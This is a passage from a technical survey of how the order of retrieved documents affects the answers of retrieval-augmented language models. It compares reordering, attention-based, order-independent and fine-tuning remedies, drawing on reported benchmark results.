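Liu, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Pointwise Mutual Information as a Performance Gauge for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, used the reader's own probabilities instead of the retriever's ranking. For a question $q$ and a context $c$, which is the retrieved documents joined in a particular order, pointwise mutual information (PMI) is

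$$\text{PMI}(q, c) = \log \frac{p(q \mid c)}{p(q)}.$$

Here $p(q \mid c)$ is the probability the model gives to the words of the question after the documents, and $p(q)$ is their probability without the documents. A question about Jill Bigelow is easier to predict after a page about *Line of Duty*, and perhaps easier still if that page is in a position the model favours. PMI can be calculated without knowing the answer, and since $p(q)$ is the same for every order, the order with the highest PMI is the one that makes the question most predictable.

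The paper also derives a link between PMI and the odds of a correct answer, but the formula includes a term that can change with the document order. The evidence for the method therefore comes from its experiments.

Testing every order would take too long, so the first of two search methods only rotates the list. It moves the first document to the end, and repeats this until each document has been first once. It then uses the rotation with the highest PMI. The second method scores each document by the PMI of the rotations that put it first and last, then arranges the documents from highest to lowest score. On 500 Google questions, each with one gold document among 20, accuracy in percent was:

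| Reader | Random order | Best rotation | Documents sorted by score | Gold document first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 62.9 | 65.2 | 65.7 | 69.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47.7 | 51.3 | 51.4 | 66.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 61.5 | 63.3 | 63.6 | 66.4 |

The better method gained between a fifth and just under half as much as putting the gold document first. On ELI5, a set of questions that need long answers and have no labelled gold document, neither method gained even 1 point. The ELI5 result is probably a better guide to how the methods would perform in working systems.

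### Sorting documents by attention

A model often gives a relevant document more attention than a distractor would get in the same place, even when it doesn't use that document in its answer. *Attention Sorting Combats Recency Bias In Long Context Language Models* (Peysakhovich and Lerer, 2023) uses this to reorder the prompt. The model generates one token, then software adds up the attention each document received and sorts the documents so that the one with the most attention comes last, next to the question. After one or more rounds, the model writes its answer.

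One round of sorting may not be enough for a model that strongly favours recent text. A gold document near the start might get more attention than its neighbours but less than a distractor near the end, so the first sort moves it only to the middle. It gets more attention there, so the next sort moves it closer to the end.

They tested the method on short biographies of fictional people, so the models could not answer from memory. With prompts of 30,000 tokens, or about 180 biographies, sorting more than doubled the accuracy of two small open models. It also brought a third model, trained to answer questions about long texts, to the level of Claude 2.

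Peysakhovich and Lerer suggested that correcting for position bias might make repeated sorting unnecessary. *Position Bias Correction Is Insufficient for One-Pass Attention Sorting* (Tang, Hu and colleagues, June 2026) tested that idea. An automated research system designed and ran the experiments and wrote the paper, which the human authors reviewed.

Their correction assumes that most documents in a long prompt are irrelevant, so the attention those documents receive mainly reflects their position. It leaves out the documents with the most attention, estimates a curve from the rest, and subtracts or divides by that curve before sorting. On 600 questions with prompts of about 28,000 tokens, accuracy in percent was:

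| Method | Llama-2-7B-32K-Instruct | YaRN-Llama-2-7B-64K |
|---|---|---|
| No sorting | 72.8 | 35.8 |
| One sort | 94.8 | 47.2 |
| One sort with correction | 94.8 | 55.8 |
| Five sorts | 95.5 | 70.7 |

For the first model, one ordinary sort already put the gold document about second from last among 166 documents, which left almost nothing to correct. For YaRN, which is strongly biased toward recent text, the correction raised accuracy by 8.7 points, but five sorts were still 14.8 points more accurate. Tang and colleagues chose the correction's settings using the same questions they tested it on. This should have inflated the corrected sort's accuracy, which makes its failure to match five sorts more convincing.

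They conclude that repeated sorting must do more than correct position bias. But a better correction might have closed more of the gap. Or YaRN may give distant documents so little attention that there is too little signal to tell a relevant one from the rest. Repeated sorting would help in that case because it moves documents closer and measures their attention again. Knowing where the corrected sort put YaRN's gold documents would help decide between these explanations.

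In both studies, the distractors were biographies of other people, which are easy to tell from the correct biography. In real search results, a distractor that is harder to tell from the correct document could also receive a lot of attention, and sorting would then move it next to the question.

### Repeating the question and pointing to a document

Putting the question both before and after the documents adds only a few tokens. In *Lost in the Middle*, this greatly improved identifier lookups but barely affected questions about documents. *Found in the Middle* (Hsieh, Chuang and colleagues, 2024) placed the question on both sides of 20 documents in every prompt, and Vicuna-7B still did worse when the gold document was in the middle.

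Developers can also tell the model where to look. Zhang, Meng and Collier, in *Can We Instruct LLMs to Compensate for Position Bias?*, found that models couldn't follow instructions that gave a relative position, such as the middle of the documents, but could follow ones that gave a document's exact index. The index helps only if the developer already knows which document matters.

### What the laboratories recommend

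AI companies' advice is mostly about where to put the question and instructions, and less about how to order the documents. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, which covers models up to Claude Fable 5.2, recommends putting long documents near the top of the prompt, above the question, instructions and examples. It also recommends wrapping each document in XML tags that show its source, and asking the model to quote relevant passages before it does the task. The guide says that putting documents first improves performance across all models, but gives no figures.

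As recently as October 2025, Anthropic's guidance said that putting the question at the end of the prompt could improve response quality "by up to 30% in tests". That figure is a maximum, so it gives little indication of the typical gain, and the current guide no longer includes it.

Anthropic's *Prompt engineering for Claude's long context window* (2023) tested models on multiple-choice questions about passages from a government document, placed within prompts of about 70,000 or 95,000 tokens. Asking the model for relevant quotes before it answered helped in every direct comparison. For Claude 2, the best prompt raised accuracy from 93.9% to 96.1%, which is 36% fewer errors, but that prompt also included examples of correctly answered questions. The experiment varied the position of the relevant passage but not that of the question, so it is more direct evidence for asking for quotes than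 for putting the question last.

Peysakhovich and Lerer point out that asking a model for quotes works a little like attention sorting. Both put the important text at the end of the prompt, but a model asked for quotes does this by writing the text out again.

Other companies' advice differs. In *Using GPT-4.1*, OpenAI says its tips for the model, which is now several generations old, are based on "extensive internal testing". *How to Master GPT-4.1 Prompts*, a third-party guide, reports that OpenAI found instructions worked best when repeated before and after long documents, and that it recommends putting them before the documents if they appear only once. Tabbit's *Gemini 3.1 Pro*, another third-party guide, reports that Google recommends putting the question after long documents, introduced by a short linking phrase.

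Part of the disagreement may arise because some advice concerns general instructions and some concerns a specific question, and the two need not go in the same place. None of this advice comes with published figures that would let a developer predict the size of the benefit for current models. Whatever its effect on accuracy, putting the question last lets a service save the documents' vectors and reuse them for the next question, because the causal mask prevents later text from affecting them.

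### Attention calibration

Hsieh and colleagues were among those who tried to correct the attention itself. They assumed that the attention a document $d$ receives at position $k$ is the sum of its relevance, a position effect and some noise:

$$\text{Attn}(d, k) = \text{rel}(d) + \text{bias}(k) + \varepsilon.$$

One remedy estimates how a document's position affects the attention it receives by putting the same dummy document at each position in turn. The dummy's relevance stays constant, so any change in the attention it receives should come from its position. Subtracting this attention from the attention a real document receives at the same position removes the bias.

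Suppose a distractor in first place gets 8 units of attention and the gold document in tenth place gets 5. If the dummy gets 7 units in first place and 2 in tenth, the corrected scores are 1 for the distractor and 3 for the gold document. The method then rescales the model's attention so that documents with higher corrected scores get more of it, without changing the total.

The corrected scores suggest that the model could recognise relevant documents in the middle. When the gold document was in the middle of 20 documents, it ranked in the top three by raw attention only 21% of the time, but in the top three by corrected score 68% of the time. Rescaling the attention raised accuracy by 6 to 15 points for gold documents in the middle and beat ordinary attention in 22 of 24 comparisons.

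Those gains came from two 7-billion-parameter models, Vicuna and Tulu 2. A model like GPT-5.2, whose accuracy varied by only about 2 points with random distractors, has much less room to improve in such a test. The simple sum is also an approximation. Hsieh and colleagues checked whether the difference in attention between two documents stayed similar at another position, and found a rank correlation of 0.76.

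Even if calibration gives every position a fair share of attention, reordering the documents can still change the reader's answer, because each document's vectors depend on the documents before it. The same is true of Contextual Normalization, which is meant to balance attention by changing characters in the text.

### Shared positions and separate documents

In an ordinary prompt, a document's place affects both its position numbers and which other documents its tokens can attend to. *Order-Independence Without Fine Tuning* (McIlroy-Young, Olson and colleagues, 2024) introduced Set-Based Prompting, which removes both effects.

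Take a prompt with a 4-token prefix, two 3-token documents, A and B, and then a question. Ordinary numbering gives different positions to A and B when they swap places. Set-Based Prompting numbers both from 5 to 7 and starts the question at 8:

| Text | Usual positions, A first | Usual positions, B first | Set-Based Prompting | What it can attend to in Set-Based Prompting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix | 1–4 | 1–4 | 1–4 | Earlier prefix tokens and itself |
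| A | 5–7 | 8–10 | 5–7 | The prefix and A up to that token |
| B | 8–10 | 5–7 | 5–7 | The prefix and B up to that token |
| Question | from 11 | from 11 | from 8 | All text up to that token |

The tokens in document A attend only to the prefix and to A, at the same distances in either order, so their vectors don't change when documents A and B swap places. The same is true of B. The first question token receives a weighted sum of information from the prefix, A and B, and this sum is the same in either order. Every later layer therefore starts from the same vectors. If the documents have different lengths, the question's position numbers start after those of the longest document.

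Both changes are necessary to guarantee the same answer when the documents are reordered. With new position numbers but the usual causal mask, only the document that came second could attend to the other. With a new mask but the usual numbers, the first document's tokens would be 4 to 6 positions from the start of the question and the second's 1 to 3. In an experiment with multiple-choice options, McIlroy-Young and colleagues found that changing only the mask reduced variation more than changing only the positions.

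*Set-LLM* (Egressy and Stühmer, 2025) shows why letting every document attend to every other in both directions fails when the documents share position numbers, even though it would also treat them equally. Suppose A is "Paris is great" and B is "London is awful", with one token per word. "Paris" and "London" are both number 5, and "great" and "awful" are both number 7, so the model can't tell which city is great and which is awful.

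Exchanging the two adjectives reverses the documents' opinions, but the prompt still contains the same words with the same numbers. If every word can attend to every other, the model cannot tell the two prompts apart. Preventing A and B from attending to each other solves this, because "great" can then attend only to the city in its own document.

Egressy and Stühmer built this mask into their system, Set-LLM, and trained models to use it. Set-LLM also lets words in the same item attend to each other in both directions. On four multiple-choice datasets, a version of Gemma 2B with shared positions but without the mask between items scored 2.6 to 6.5 points lower than the full method.

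### Accuracy and what separate reading loses

Set-LLM's main benefit is consistency. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, the ordinary fine-tuned Gemma 2B averaged 55.2% over all orders of the answer options but got only 23.7% of the questions right in every order. Set-LLM scored 57.8% and gave the same answers in every order. Across five base models and four datasets, it beat the ordinary model's average in 18 of 20 comparisons.

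The items in these tests were short answer options, which a model can usually understand independently. Retrieved documents often depend more on each other, so the results may not apply to RAG.

Set-Based Prompting needs no training, but its accuracy is less impressive. On a multiple-choice exam, Llama 2 models using it scored within or above the middle half of their scores from all 24 option orders. Llama 3 scored about as low as it did with the worst order.

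McIlroy-Young and colleagues also tested it on ten documents, one of which contained the answer. Splitting the documents into a few groups worked better than separating all ten. Documents could still attend to earlier ones in their group, so the most accurate version was not fully order-independent. Separating all ten removes more order effects but makes the input less like the model's training text.

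The cinema chunks from the previous section illustrate the loss. The chunk that says "It closed in 1987" can't attend to the one that names the Regal, and the shared position numbers don't show that the two chunks were neighbours. The question can attend to both, but nothing in their arrangement shows whether "it" was the Regal or the Odeon. A policy and its later amendment could cause similar trouble unless the text says which is newer.

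Labels can also break the guarantee that document order won't affect the answer. If the template puts "Document 1" and "Document 2" above the texts, reordering the documents changes each one's label. McIlroy-Young and colleagues found that numbering the answer options improved accuracy, so removing labels to protect the guarantee may lower accuracy.

### Earlier methods that encode documents separately

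Other methods kept documents apart before Set-Based Prompting did. Parallel Context Windows (Ratner et al., 2023) also prevents attention between documents and gives them the same positions. Structured Prompting (Hao et al., 2022) does this too, but it reduces the attention from the answer's tokens to the documents, because many parallel documents can otherwise take up too much of the model's attention.

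*Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared Parallel Context Windows and Structured Prompting with ordinary prompts. When Llama-3-8B-Instruct had to choose the better of two answers, it scored 64.8% with ordinary prompts in random order, 61.7% with Parallel Context Windows and 60.8% with Structured Prompting. Llama-3-70B-Instruct did poorly with both methods when answering questions from 10 or 20 documents. Set-Based Prompting makes the same two changes as Parallel Context Windows, so it would probably have done poorly in that test as well.

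*MHA-RAG* (2025) uses a different design. It turns each retrieved example into vectors and combines them into a soft prompt, which is a set of vectors that the model receives in place of text. Each part of the soft prompt is a weighted sum

$$z = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \alpha_k v_k,$$

where $v_k$ is the vector for example $k$ and the weight $\alpha_k$ depends on how well that example matches the input. Reordering the examples only reorders the terms, so $z$ stays the same. But compressing a document into a few vectors could lose exact details, such as the spelling of an actress's name.

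### PINE: attention between documents without input order

Wang and colleagues' own method, PINE, makes the reader order-independent while still letting it use one document to interpret another. In each layer, it works as follows:

1. Every document can attend to every other document in both directions. Within a document, each token still attends only to itself and earlier tokens.
2. For each document, the model measures how well the other documents match it, before adding any information about position. Dividing by length stops longer documents from getting higher scores automatically.
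3. The model then assigns position numbers. The document it is updating comes last, and the others come before it, with the most important one closest.
4. The question and the answer's tokens rank the documents by importance in the same way.

Suppose the search returns a cast page, a biography of Polly Walker and a newspaper review. When the model updates the biography, it might number the pages in the order review, cast page, biography. When it updates the cast page, it might use the order review, biography, cast page. The text doesn't move, and its original order doesn't affect the numbering.

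On the original 20-document test, PINE scored 2.0 points lower than Llama-3-70B-Instruct's average with ordinary prompts, but with 10 documents it scored 1.2 points higher. Average accuracy is therefore about the same, but an unfavorable document order can no longer lower accuracy. PINE helped more when the same model compared two answers to reasoning questions, raising accuracy from 78.9% to 87.6%.

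The importance ranking matters mainly for guaranteeing that document order doesn't affect the answer, since without it the documents would keep their original position numbers. Removing the ranking lowered accuracy in the document test by only 0.3 points on average, and by 1.5 points with 20 documents. Putting the most important documents furthest away worked less well, probably because rotary encoding tends to favour nearby text in these models.

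With PINE, the chunk about the closing date can attend to the chunk that names the Regal. But PINE doesn't preserve the fact that one directly followed the other, and it may rank the Odeon page as more important. It therefore suits documents whose order carries no meaning. If the documents are consecutive steps of a procedure, a developer could first join them into one document, because PINE keeps word order within a document.

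### Combining answers from several orders

A developer can also run an ordinary model on several orders of the documents and use the most common answer. If the vote covers every possible order, the result doesn't depend on the original order, except when a tie needs a random choice. But with five documents, this takes 120 answers per question.

Voting over only the rotations of the document order requires one answer per document, but the winner can still depend on the starting order. With documents A, B and C, the rotations of ABC are ABC, BCA and CAB, and the rotations of ACB are ACB, CBA and BAC. The two votes share no order, so they may produce different winners.

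A majority vote over a few random orders reduces the instability without removing it. If a question has two possible answers and the model is right in 70% of orders, two single runs with random orders disagree 42% of the time. Two votes, each over five random orders, disagree about 27% of the time, and each vote is right about 84% of the time. But voting makes the model's usual answer more stable even when that answer is wrong. If the model is right in only 30% of orders, the vote is right about 16% of the time.

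Long answers are harder to combine because two correct ones rarely have the same wording. In Stable-RAG, Zhang and colleagues combine the model's internal vectors instead. They run the model with several document orders, group the resulting vectors by similarity, and generate an answer from the centre of a group that represents the dominant pattern. They report better accuracy and consistency than strong alternatives on three question sets. As with voting, the dominant pattern can still produce a wrong answer.

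### Computing cost and access

With 20 documents, the costs differ enormously:

| Method | Approximate extra computing | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Reordering by rank | Almost none | Prompt |
| Repeating the question | A few tokens | Prompt |
| Best rotation by PMI | 20 passes over the prompt, without writing answers | Probabilities of prompt tokens |
| Five attention sorts | 5 passes over the prompt | Attention weights |
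| Attention calibration | About 20 passes over the prompt | Attention computation |
| Set-Based Prompting | None, and slightly less attention work | Attention computation |
| Set-LLM | Fine-tuning, then slower 32-bit arithmetic | Weights and attention computation |
| PINE | About 8 times the running time | Attention computation |
| Vote over 20 rotations | 19 more answers | Prompt |
| Vote over all orders | More than $10^{18}$ answers | Prompt |

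Processing the prompt usually takes much less time than writing the answer, because a model processes the prompt's tokens in parallel but writes the answer one token at a time. On ELI5, with ten documents per question, choosing a rotation by PMI added 0.8 seconds to the average of 10 seconds it took to write an answer. PINE's slowdown comes from code that Wang and colleagues had not optimised, so optimising it could make PINE faster.

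Set-LLM needs 32-bit arithmetic because reordering the items can still change the order in which numbers are added, and the resulting rounding differences can build up over many layers. Egressy and Stühmer saw no inconsistencies with 32-bit numbers, which are more precise than the 16-bit numbers they used in training.

Most commercial services don't give customers access to attention or to the probabilities of prompt tokens. Customers can change the prompt or take a vote over several answers, but only the provider could offer a model whose answers don't depend on the order of the documents.

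## Remedies that train the model to give stable answers

A developer who can retrain the model can teach it to give the same correct answer however the documents are arranged. For example, the training data might include the *Line of Duty* question with the cast page first in one prompt and last in another, with "Polly Walker" as the target both times. The trained model then answers from a single prompt, using no more compute than usual. Training can make the model less sensitive to document order, but it can't guarantee that order has no effect, as Set-LLM's mask does.

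The main methods differ in what the model learns from. Training on shuffled data trains the model to give the same answer when the documents appear in different orders. Distillation trains it to imitate its own behaviour when the gold document is in a better position. Preference training shows it a right and a wrong answer and raises the probability of the right one relative to the wrong one.

Early methods needed a lot of data. *Never Lost in the Middle* (2023) introduced position-agnostic training, which breaks question answering over long texts into smaller steps. *Make Your LLM Fully Utilize the Context* (2024) used information-intensive training, in which a language model wrote questions about individual 128-token segments, and each segment could appear anywhere in a text of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens. The training set had about 1.75 million examples, 300,000 of which required facts from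 several segments. More recent methods use a few thousand examples.

### What the order of training documents teaches

Fine-tuning can create a position bias as well as remove one. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Make Position Uninformative*, show how this follows from the training data. Suppose each training prompt has one gold document, and the distractors stay in search order with the most convincing first. For document $x_j$ in position $j$, the best possible reader would use a weight proportional to

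$$\pi(j)\,\frac{F_1(x_j)}{F_{0,j}(x_j)}.$$

Here $\pi(j)$ is how often the gold document appears in position $j$ during training, $F_1$ is the probability that a gold document looks like $x_j$, and $F_{0,j}$ is the probability that a distractor in position $j$ looks like $x_j$. Suppose 80% of gold documents contain a cast list, as do 40% of distractors in the first position but only 10% of those in the last. A page with a cast list then gets a ratio of 2 when it comes first and 8 when it comes last, so the reader learns to give it four times as much weight in the last position. If training shuffles the distractors and puts the gold document in every position equally often, the ratio no longer depends on position.

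They tested this by fine-tuning Vicuna-7B on the same questions with the documents arranged differently. Accuracy in percent on 452 questions with 20 documents was:

| Training | Gold first | Average of 5th, 10th and 15th | Gold last | Average of all five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.8 | 52.3 | 63.5 | 56.6 |
| Reference answers, distractors in search order | 53.3 | 65.4 | 67.5 | 63.4 |
| Reference answers, distractors shuffled | 62.2 | 65.2 | 65.3 | 64.6 |
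| Model's own answers, distractors shuffled | 58.4 | 64.7 | 73.9 | 65.3 |

Training on documents in search order lowered the model's score by 9.5 points when the gold document came first, while shuffling them avoided almost all of that loss. Reversing the search order moved the bias back towards the start, as the formula predicts. A developer who fine-tunes on a retriever's unshuffled output could therefore train the model to rely less on the top result.

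Some developers already shuffle the retrieved documents during training. *A Unified Model and Document Representation for On-Device Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) randomises their order for this reason, and *OpenDecoder* (2026) shuffles lists to which it has added irrelevant documents. *FinRAG-12B* (2026), which describes a question-answering model for banks, places the relevant passages at random but uses early positions more often. Its formula amounts to picking a number at random and then choosing a position up to that number with equal probability. If the number is the length of the list in that prompt, every position is equally likely among lists of the same length. If the lists are longer than that, the model could learn a mild preference for early passages.

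Shuffling may not be enough for very long prompts. *FocuSFT* (2026) argues that a model's existing position bias also affects fine-tuning, so the model learns less from text it already neglects.

### Learning from a better-placed document

The last row of the table is Ma and colleagues' own method, Exchangeable Self-Distillation (ExSD). Before ExSD training, the model answers each question with only the gold document in the prompt. Training then teaches it to give the same answer when that document is somewhere among 19 shuffled distractors. The method requires a label for which document contains the answer, but not the answer itself. Training Vicuna-7B took 2,287 examples and 51 minutes on one GPU.

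By default, ExSD discards examples where the model's own answer is wrong. Without this filter, about a quarter of the training targets were wrong, yet Vicuna's accuracy hardly changed. This suggests that the training mostly teaches the model which text to use rather than new facts.

Pos2Distill, an earlier method from Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Position Bias Mitigates Position Bias*, learns from the prompt with the gold document first among the distractors. They noticed that errors caused by reordering often start at a single token. If someone corrects that token, the model usually completes the answer correctly. Pos2Distill therefore compares the model's probabilities at every token of the answer, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

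$$\text{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_w P(w) \log \frac{P(w)}{Q(w)}.$$

$P$ is the original model's probability distribution when the gold document comes first, and $Q$ is the trained model's distribution when the gold document is elsewhere. If only two words are possible and the correct one has a probability of 0.9 under $P$ and 0.5 under $Q$, the divergence is 0.37. It falls to zero when the distributions match.

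The method gives more weight to positions where the two differ most. It also has an "anchor", an extra term that keeps the model's behaviour with the gold document in first place close to the original. On Google questions with 20 documents, adding these parts one at a time gave Qwen1.5-7B the following accuracy in percent:

| Training | Gold 1st | 5th | 10th | 15th | 20th | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
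| None | 73.6 | 57.3 | 56.9 | 57.3 | 60.9 | 61.2 |
| Copying the answer's text | 61.7 | 58.7 | 58.9 | 59.9 | 61.9 | 60.2 |
| Matching probabilities | 61.7 | 64.3 | 65.6 | 66.4 | 67.6 | 65.1 |
| With more weight on difficult positions | 64.5 | 66.5 | 67.8 | 67.3 | 67.4 | 66.7 |
| With the anchor | 69.9 | 67.3 | 68.1 | 69.1 | 67.5 | 68.4 |

The spread fell from 16.7 points to 2.6. But the score with the gold document in first place dropped by 3.7 points, so a system whose retriever nearly always ranks that document first could end up slightly worse.

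A second version of Pos2Distill handles multi-hop questions. The model writes out its reasoning with the two gold documents at the end of the prompt, then learns to reproduce that reasoning when those documents are elsewhere. On MuSiQue, this raised Qwen2.5-7B's overall score from 28.7% to 46.2%. LongFaith, which fine-tunes on reasoning without varying the placement this way, reached 43.3%, so most of the rise probably came from learning the task. The two methods differed more in stability. On two-hop questions, Pos2Distill cut the gap between the best and worst of 12 placements from 11.6 points to 4.8, while LongFaith cut it only to 9.3.

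Pos2Distill did much less well when Ma and colleagues reimplemented it. Vicuna's average rose by 0.8 points and Qwen2.5-7B's by 2.2, compared with 8.7 and 9.4 for ExSD. This wasn't a full replication, because they trained a small set of added weights and usually sampled one new position per question, whereas Wang and colleagues recommend four to six. However, sampling four positions on a quarter of the questions didn't help Vicuna.

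The source of the targets may explain part of the difference. Vicuna scored 62.8% with the gold document first among 20, but answered 76% of the training questions correctly from the gold document alone. The questions and scoring differed, but the gap suggests that distractors lower accuracy even when the gold document is well placed. ExSD can teach the model to ignore distractors, while Pos2Distill trains it on answers that distractors have already affected.

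ExSD's results on Qwen2.5-7B fit this explanation. With 20 documents, average accuracy rose by 9.4 points, and accuracy with the gold document first rose by 6.4 points. Much of the improvement therefore came from more accurate answers wherever the gold document appeared, not from smaller differences between positions.

### How Stable-RAG works

Stable-RAG aims to make a model's answers less sensitive to the order of the retrieved documents. To measure this sensitivity, Zhang and colleagues kept the gold document in one of five positions and reordered the other four. On 1,000 Google questions, Llama-3-8B's "perturbation success rate" was 50.8% with the gold document first and 84.4% with it last.

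They define this rate as the proportion of reorderings that produce a wrong answer "among 1,000 randomly sampled instances". It is probably the share of questions that the model gets wrong in at least one order, since a model that was wrong in 84% of all orders would be much less accurate than Llama-3-8B is. That share may include questions the model gets wrong in every order, so the share that flip between right and wrong could be lower. The Qwen3 models were also sensitive to order, though the larger ones were somewhat more stable.

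To build its training data, Stable-RAG takes the top five search results for a question and does the following:

1. It runs the model on all 120 orders, stopping just before the first word of the answer. Each run leaves a vector at the last token of the prompt, which largely determines the answer that would follow.
2. It groups similar vectors with spectral clustering. This method treats the vectors as a network with stronger links between more similar ones, and cuts it where the links are weak.
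3. It lets the model write one answer for each group, from the order whose vector is closest to the group's centre.
4. It compares these answers with the reference answer and creates a training pair according to the result.

Grouping saves work because the model writes a few answers instead of 120. It is not perfect. When the researchers checked whether one answer represented its whole group, the match scored 83.9 out of 100 for Llama-3-8B and 87.6 for Qwen3-8B. The training pairs are as follows:

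| Answers across the groups | Preferred answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| All right | No training pair | No training pair |
| Some right, some wrong | The most common right answer | The most common wrong answer |
| All wrong, but the documents contain the answer | The reference answer | "I don't know" |
| All wrong, and the documents lack the answer | "I don't know" | The most common wrong answer |

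The model then learns from the pairs through direct preference optimisation (DPO). Let $r(y)$ be the probability of answer $y$ under the model in training, divided by its probability under the original model. For a preferred answer $y^+$ and a rejected answer $y^-$, DPO minimises

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{r(y^+)}{r(y^-)}\right),$$

where $\sigma$ converts any number to one between 0 and 1. The constant $\beta$, here 0.4, controls how strongly the training responds to changes in these probabilities. At the start the two models are the same and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of "Polly Walker" and halves that of a wrong name, the loss falls to 0.45.

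The choice of pairs trains the model to give stable answers, because the rejected answers include ones that it gives only in some document orders. The formula itself does not compare two orders of the same documents. The clustering is needed only to build the training data, so the trained model answers from one order, like any other reader model.

### How much of Stable-RAG's gain is stability

Zhang and colleagues tested on three question sets with two retrievers. Substring accuracy counts an answer as right if it contains the reference answer, while F1 also penalises extra words. The averages were:

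| Training | Llama-3-8B, substring | Llama-3-8B, F1 | Qwen3-8B, substring | Qwen3-8B, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.7 | 47.8 | 48.1 | 50.6 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 42.1 | 43.3 | 41.2 | 42.7 |
| Pos2Distill | 47.3 | 48.4 | 48.5 | 50.9 |
| Standard DPO | 50.3 | – | – | – |
| Stable-RAG | 52.3 | 52.2 | 50.3 | 52.4 |

The most useful comparison is with standard DPO, which also trains the model to prefer right answers and to say "I don't know" when the documents lack the answer, but doesn't use different document orders. Standard DPO accounts for 4.6 of Llama's 6.7-point gain, which leaves about 2 points for the order-based pairs. Stable-RAG scored higher than standard DPO in five of six comparisons and about a point lower in the sixth.

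Zhang and colleagues report results from a single seed, which is not enough to confirm a 2-point advantage. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) rewarded a model for giving the same answer to a logic problem however it was presented. Changing only the random seed moved the model's stability score by 1.3 to 2.8 points, enough to explain the apparent effect of the reward.

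Longer answers may also account for some of the gain, because they are more likely to contain the reference answer. After DPO, one of Llama's answers changed from "1913" to "introduced in April 1913". Ma and colleagues found that a prompt change raised Vicuna's substring accuracy by 8.2 points, but the difference vanished when they cut both sets of answers to 20 words. Llama's F1 rose by 4.4 points, less than its substring accuracy did. Qwen gained about 2 points on both measures, so length probably matters less there.

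Learning to abstain explains little of the gain in substring accuracy, because that metric counts "I don't know" as wrong. With the Contriever retriever, training only on questions with both right and wrong answers raised Llama's average from 45.1% to 52.0%, compared with 53.0% for the full method. The other training pairs mainly affect when the model declines to answer. When it had no evidence and couldn't answer from memory, the model abstained 21.8% of the time after training with the full method, but never after training with the reduced version.

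Stable-RAG did make answers more stable, lowering the perturbation success rate from 50.8% to 28.3% when the gold document came first and from 84.4% to 73.0% when it came last. Pos2Distill reached similar rates in the same test (29.5% and 73.2%), but its average accuracy was 5 points lower. Stable-RAG's higher accuracy must therefore come mostly from something other than stability, such as training directly on right and wrong answers.

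### Reinforcement learning across orders

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers during training, and software scores them. *Towards Order Fairness* (Chu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used this method because ordinary fine-tuning on copies of each question with the documents shuffled had worked poorly. For that fine-tuning, the researchers took 2,000 questions with five documents each and arranged the documents in eight orders. They measured consistency as the average share of the eight orders that give the most common answer, right or wrong. Fine-tuning on all eight orders instead of one raised Llama-3.2-3B's consistency on SearchQA from 81.2% to 86.5%, but lowered its accuracy from 58.7% to 56.3%. On SQuAD, another question set, accuracy fell by 15.6 points and consistency also fell.

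This seems to contradict Ma and colleagues, whose shuffled training worked well. But Chu and colleagues updated all the model's weights and made three passes over the data, so the model saw each question and its answer 24 times. Ma and colleagues showed each question once and trained added weights equal to 0.25% of the model's size. The repetition may have led Chu and colleagues' model to memorise answers instead of reading the documents. Training on eight identical copies of each question would test this.

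Chu and colleagues' alternative, Dual Group Advantage Optimization (DGAO), adapts a common method called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). GRPO makes an answer more likely if it scores above the average for its group, so it learns nothing from a group in which every answer is right. DGAO groups the answers to one question in eight orders and gives each answer the score

$$A = \alpha(\bar{R} - b) + (1-\alpha)(R - \bar{R}),$$

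where $R$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, $\bar{R}$ is the average over the eight orders, and $b$ is the average over all questions in the batch. The first term is meant to reward stability and the second to reward accuracy.

The main experiments use $\alpha = 0.5$, which makes the two $\bar{R}$ terms cancel and leaves a score of $(R - b)/2$. This score depends only on whether the answer is right and how well the model did on the whole batch, with no separate reward for stability. DGAO still differs from GRPO because it reinforces the answers to a question that the model gets right in all eight orders.

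With DGAO, Llama-3.2-3B reached 62.5% accuracy and 84.7% consistency on SearchQA, which were 3.8 and 3.5 points higher than with fine-tuning on one document order. The higher accuracy alone could explain the rise in consistency, since correct answers agree with each other. Raising $\alpha$ to 0.8 adds a reward for questions the model answers correctly in more orders. This increased consistency to 87.5% but reduced accuracy to 59.8%.

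Other work directly rewards the model for agreement between its answers. *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO* (2026) rewards consistent answers when the answer options are reordered, and also rewards correct ones. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval Augmented Systems With Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) rewards similar answers to paraphrases of the same question. Each paraphrase triggers its own search, so both the documents and their order can change.

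That study also tested the two rewards separately and together, using Qwen2.5-3B on trivia questions. Rewarding only agreement gave 51.5% exact matches, and a judge model rated 79.0% of answers to different paraphrases as agreeing. Rewarding only accuracy gave 54.0% exact matches and 75.0% agreement, while rewarding both gave 60.0% and 81.8%. The combination may have worked best because a model rewarded only for agreement can learn to give the same wrong answer every time.

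### Other retrievers, longer prompts and new formats

The gains usually carry over to other retrievers. Stable-RAG still helped when Zhang and colleagues trained it on one retriever's results and tested it on another's. ExSD, trained with distractors from BM25, raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy by 4.0 to 5.5 points when the documents were in a real retriever's order. It did not reduce accuracy on questions whose gold document already came first.

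These remedies also help with lists longer than those used in training. After Pos2Distill training on lists of 20 documents, Mistral-7B averaged 67.2% with 50 documents, up from 63.1%, and its spread fell from 17.8 points to 3.0. Training with DGAO on lists of five documents raised accuracy on SQuAD with 64 documents from 49.3% to 52.8%, but raised consistency by less than a point.

Larger models tend to gain less. ExSD raised average accuracy by 9.4 points for the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, 5.8 for the 14-billion version and 4.5 for the 32-billion version. Pos2Distill raised the 32-billion model's average on Google questions by about 3 points and cut its spread from 7.0 to 3.8. The models trained in these studies have at most 32 billion parameters, and none is a current frontier model.

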